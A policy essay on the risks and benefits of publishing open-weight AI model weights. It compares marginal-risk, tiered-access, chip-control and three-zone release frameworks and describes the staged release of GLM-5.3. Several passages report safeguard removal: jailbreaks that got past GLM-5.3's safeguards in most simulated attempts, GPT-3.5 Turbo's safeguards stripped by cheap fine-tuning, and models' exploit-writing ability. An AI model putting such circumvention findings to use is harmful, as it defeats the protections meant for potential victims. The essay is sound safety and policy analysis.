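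How much this helps is disputed. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the previous version, GLM-5.2, to help defend itself during a security breach involving OpenAI. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. A critic, Papadatos, calls this overstated because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, faster than a hospital can. Evidence from October supports Papadatos. Ament, Edelman and colleagues (2026) found in *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* that GLM-5.3 could turn published security fixes for a web browser into working attacks before users had received the update. Publishing a fix can therefore help attackers for a while.

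Finally, some users of open weights have no good substitute, unlike most organisations that considered a blockchain. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis without a phone signal, because the model is on the phone. Others can't let their data leave the building, or need a model that its provider can't change or discontinue.

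These benefits depend on owning a copy of a model, but not always the most powerful one. A model that recognises leaf diseases on a phone poses no danger to a hospital network, so a strict rule for the most capable models would do the farmers little harm. It would do more harm to security teams that need to run a strong model on confidential code, safety researchers who study the weights themselves, and governments that don't want to depend on a foreign company.

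### Comparing a model with what is already available

The best-known alternative to a strict rule is to judge a release by its marginal risk, which Zhang defines as the degree to which a model increases risks beyond what is already within reach. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues set out this approach in 2024. On this view, attackers already have search engines, textbooks and other models, so withholding a model that adds nothing to these protects nobody and deprives everyone else of its benefits.

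The calculation above needs one more factor, s, the share of the harm that would not have happened without this release:

p · s · H > B · t

If attackers could do 90% of the damage with models they already have, s is 0.1. The six-month wait is then worthwhile only if the chance of discovering a serious hazard is above 12%.

OpenAI made a comparison of this kind before it released gpt-oss in August 2025. According to Zhang, gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below a leading closed model on practical laboratory knowledge in biology, and open-weight models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models in the test came within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts. OpenAI's researchers concluded that the release could add new biological capabilities. Still, a developer in this position can argue that even a model close to expert level adds little if its rivals' models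 are also close to that level.

Whether a model seems safe to release depends heavily on which models it is compared with. Moonshot compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with proprietary models, whose developers can block attackers. DeepSeek's policy uses open-weight models, which are closer to what an attacker can use freely. However, once any developer publishes a more dangerous model, the level of danger that DeepSeek's policy permits also rises.

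Small increases can also add up, as Tse and colleagues warn. Suppose every new model makes attacks 5% more damaging than they were with the models before it. After 15 releases, the damage has slightly more than doubled:

1.05¹⁵ ≈ 2.08

Each of the 15 developers could truthfully say that its own model had added little. Tse and colleagues want developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. Comparing new models with those from, say, two years earlier would show the build-up, but it wouldn't settle which developer has to stop.

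### The argument that restriction reduces safety

Gomes, an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open weights can make the world less safe if people have no well-governed alternative. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and 30 of those offer the graphics processors that large models need. A health ministry elsewhere can either adapt an open-weight model on its own servers or send its data abroad. If governments restrict open models, Gomes expects users to turn to unapproved tools, smuggled hardware and providers outside Western regulation, where nobody can monitor them.

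As evidence of displacement, Gomes cites a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of advanced chips despite US export controls. In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, 69% suspected or knew that employees were using prohibited AI tools. Both examples show that people evade restrictions, but neither involves weights that a developer never published. A smuggler can buy a chip in one country and carry it to another, but would have to steal a file that exists only on a company's servers. Most people refused such a file would probably use a weaker open model or a foreign chatbot, which may harm a country's independence without making an attack more likely.

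A better argument for release is that closed models have similar weaknesses. Gomes cites an experiment in which researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But OpenAI could block that method for everyone after learning of it, which the developer of a downloaded model can't do.

Gomes doesn't propose leaving open models alone. The paper's alternative is to build controls into AI chips, starting with three rules:

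- Chips keep a signed record of large training runs.
- Each copy of a highly capable model is tied to approved hardware, so that nobody can duplicate it without permission.
- Chips check in regularly with an authority and lose some of their capabilities if they don't.

Together, these rules could come close to a recall, since an authority might refuse to let a dangerous model run. They would also end free copying for the most capable models, which is a large part of what makes them open. Older chips without the controls would remain in use for years, as Gomes concedes, and an attacker could use them.

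### Openness in proportion to demonstrated safety

*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025), a paper from the Brussels think tank Centre for Future Generations, argues that developers should publish a model's weights only if they can show credible evidence that they can control the risks. Under this proposal, most models would probably remain open, and developers wouldn't have to withdraw existing ones. For a more dangerous model with clear scientific value, approved researchers could download the weights, much as they can apply for medical data from the UK Biobank. Others could experiment with the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment, without getting the file. Özcan and colleagues accept that some future models may be too dangerous for any open tier.

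This proposal is the closest to the ledger rule, and it has the same difficulty with proof. If Krueger is right that tests can't show safety, no highly capable model could honestly qualify for the open tier unless the standard were weakened, for example to surviving a fixed set of attacks. Approved downloads can also leak, as Meta's LLaMA did after about a week. Leaks are less likely with sandboxes because the weights stay with the developer.

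A tier system also does little if only some developers follow it. As an example, Özcan and colleagues note that in 2025 Anthropic flagged a potentially high risk from weapons-related knowledge in its closed model Opus 4, while DeepSeek published the weights of a model that did better on general benchmarks. US policy hasn't closed this gap. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban on open models in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. According to The Next Web, the White House's voluntary review of new models reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far.

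### Three zones in the Concordia AI and Z.AI framework

The November 2026 framework by Tse and colleagues tries to combine these ideas. Z.AI, one of the two organisations behind it, publishes open-weight models itself and so has an interest in the result. The framework sorts models into three zones:

- **Green:** the developer may publish the weights. The risk has to be acceptable even for versions from which someone has removed the safeguards.
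- **Yellow:** the risk is tolerable only with additional measures. The developer can release the model in stages, give it to approved researchers, or offer it on its own servers while it decides about the weights.
- **Red:** the developer suspends the release until it has evaluated the model again.

An open-weight model reaches the stricter zones at a lower level of capability than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can assess the whole service, including filters and monitoring, while the developer of an open one has to assess the most dangerous version that a skilled and well-funded team could make by fine-tuning. For example, a model that is good at finding software flaws might be acceptable as a hosted service, if its developer can stop most misuse on its own servers, but unacceptable as a download.

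The threshold also depends on how well society can cope with an attack. A model that is too dangerous to release today might be acceptable once hospitals have updated their software. This is sensible, but the framework doesn't specify how much lower the thresholds for open weights should be or how to measure society's ability to cope. Two developers could therefore put the same model in different zones, and each would probably favor a zone that allows release.

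If a developer moves a model to the red zone after publishing it, nobody can reverse the release, so the framework relies on "ecosystem-level responses". In practice, hosting platforms could restrict access to copies, check who their customers are and watch for misuse. This is more realistic than the EDPB's suggestion that a controller may have to delete a whole blockchain. But someone who already has the file can ignore these measures, so the red zone protects people mainly if the developer classifies the model correctly before release.

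### The staged release of GLM-5.3

Tse and colleagues present GLM-5.3 as an example of staged release. Z.AI had trained the model to find software flaws by letting it practise in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But the company writes on its model page, *GLM-5.3*, that the ability to hack "developed faster than we expected". On ExploitBench, a test of exploiting real flaws, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and GLM-5.2 scored 24.4%, although both started from the same base model.

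Z.AI announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but at first gave access only to selected security partners. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the company published the weights after two weeks of safety evaluation with those partners. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese lab had previously given safety publicly as the reason for such a delay.

The delay gave the partners a short head start and Z.AI a chance to cancel the release. It didn't make the published model safer, apart from safeguards that users can remove. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple techniques got past those safeguards in 64% to 100% of simulated attempts. The researchers work for Anthropic, a competitor, and their finding that the same techniques failed against Claude suits their employer. But even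 much better safeguards would be vulnerable to fine-tuning.

The model's page on Hugging Face later showed 410,074 downloads in a month and 37 compressed versions. Download counts are inflated, but there are still far too many copies to recall. OpenAI and Anthropic instead require organisations to register for access to the models that are most capable of hacking, and that restriction doesn't expire after two weeks.

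### How much time a withheld release buys

If leading developers keep their weights private, defenders can use the models before attackers get something similar without safeguards. How long this head start lasts depends on how far open models trail closed ones. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), the most detailed study of hacking ability, put the lag at four to seven months. AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months for models released between January and September 2025.

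AISI gave the models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it. AISI also had the models attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. The attack would take a human expert around 20 hours, and GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released almost seven months earlier. The network had no defenders, so the results may overstate what the models could do against a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

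Newer figures differ in what they measure:

- Lee and Barry (2026), in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, put GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind on hacking in October. They used a different set of tests from AISI's, so this doesn't show that the gap has widened.
- Kimi K3.1 Pro, which roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in AISI's later tests, became downloadable just under five months after the release of Mythos 5.
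- For general ability, Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, found an average lag of four months between January and May.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, calculated that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind in general ability when its weights came out on 4 November. Amazon's Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on its release on 1 December.

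The true lag may be longer. An undated analysis of 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?*, found open models four to six months behind on public tests but eight to ten months behind on tests whose questions are secret. Developers can train for public tests, deliberately or not. Raschka adds that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they hadn't released.

A few months of early access can help defenders. Fasano and colleagues report that selected defenders used Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from the public, to find more than 10,000 flaws in important software. Finding a flaw doesn't fix it on every hospital computer, but those defenders had much longer than the two weeks Z.AI gave its partners.

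These figures measure what a closed developer gains by keeping its weights private. For an open-weight developer, the relevant time is how long it takes a rival to publish an equally dangerous model. If Moonshot had withheld Kimi K3.1 Pro, attackers could have turned to DeepSeek's comparable model. Withholding one model may therefore barely delay attackers, but if all the leading open-weight developers withheld theirs, the delay could be months.

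The value of that time also depends on the hazard. Software companies can repair many flaws in six months, but nobody can protect a whole population against a new pathogen that quickly. AISI's results cover only hacking, so the lag may differ in biology. For a model that could help someone make a pathogen, a staged release would probably do little more than postpone the danger. To prevent it, the developer would have to filter that knowledge out of the training data, as in *Deep Ignorance*, or withhold the weights.
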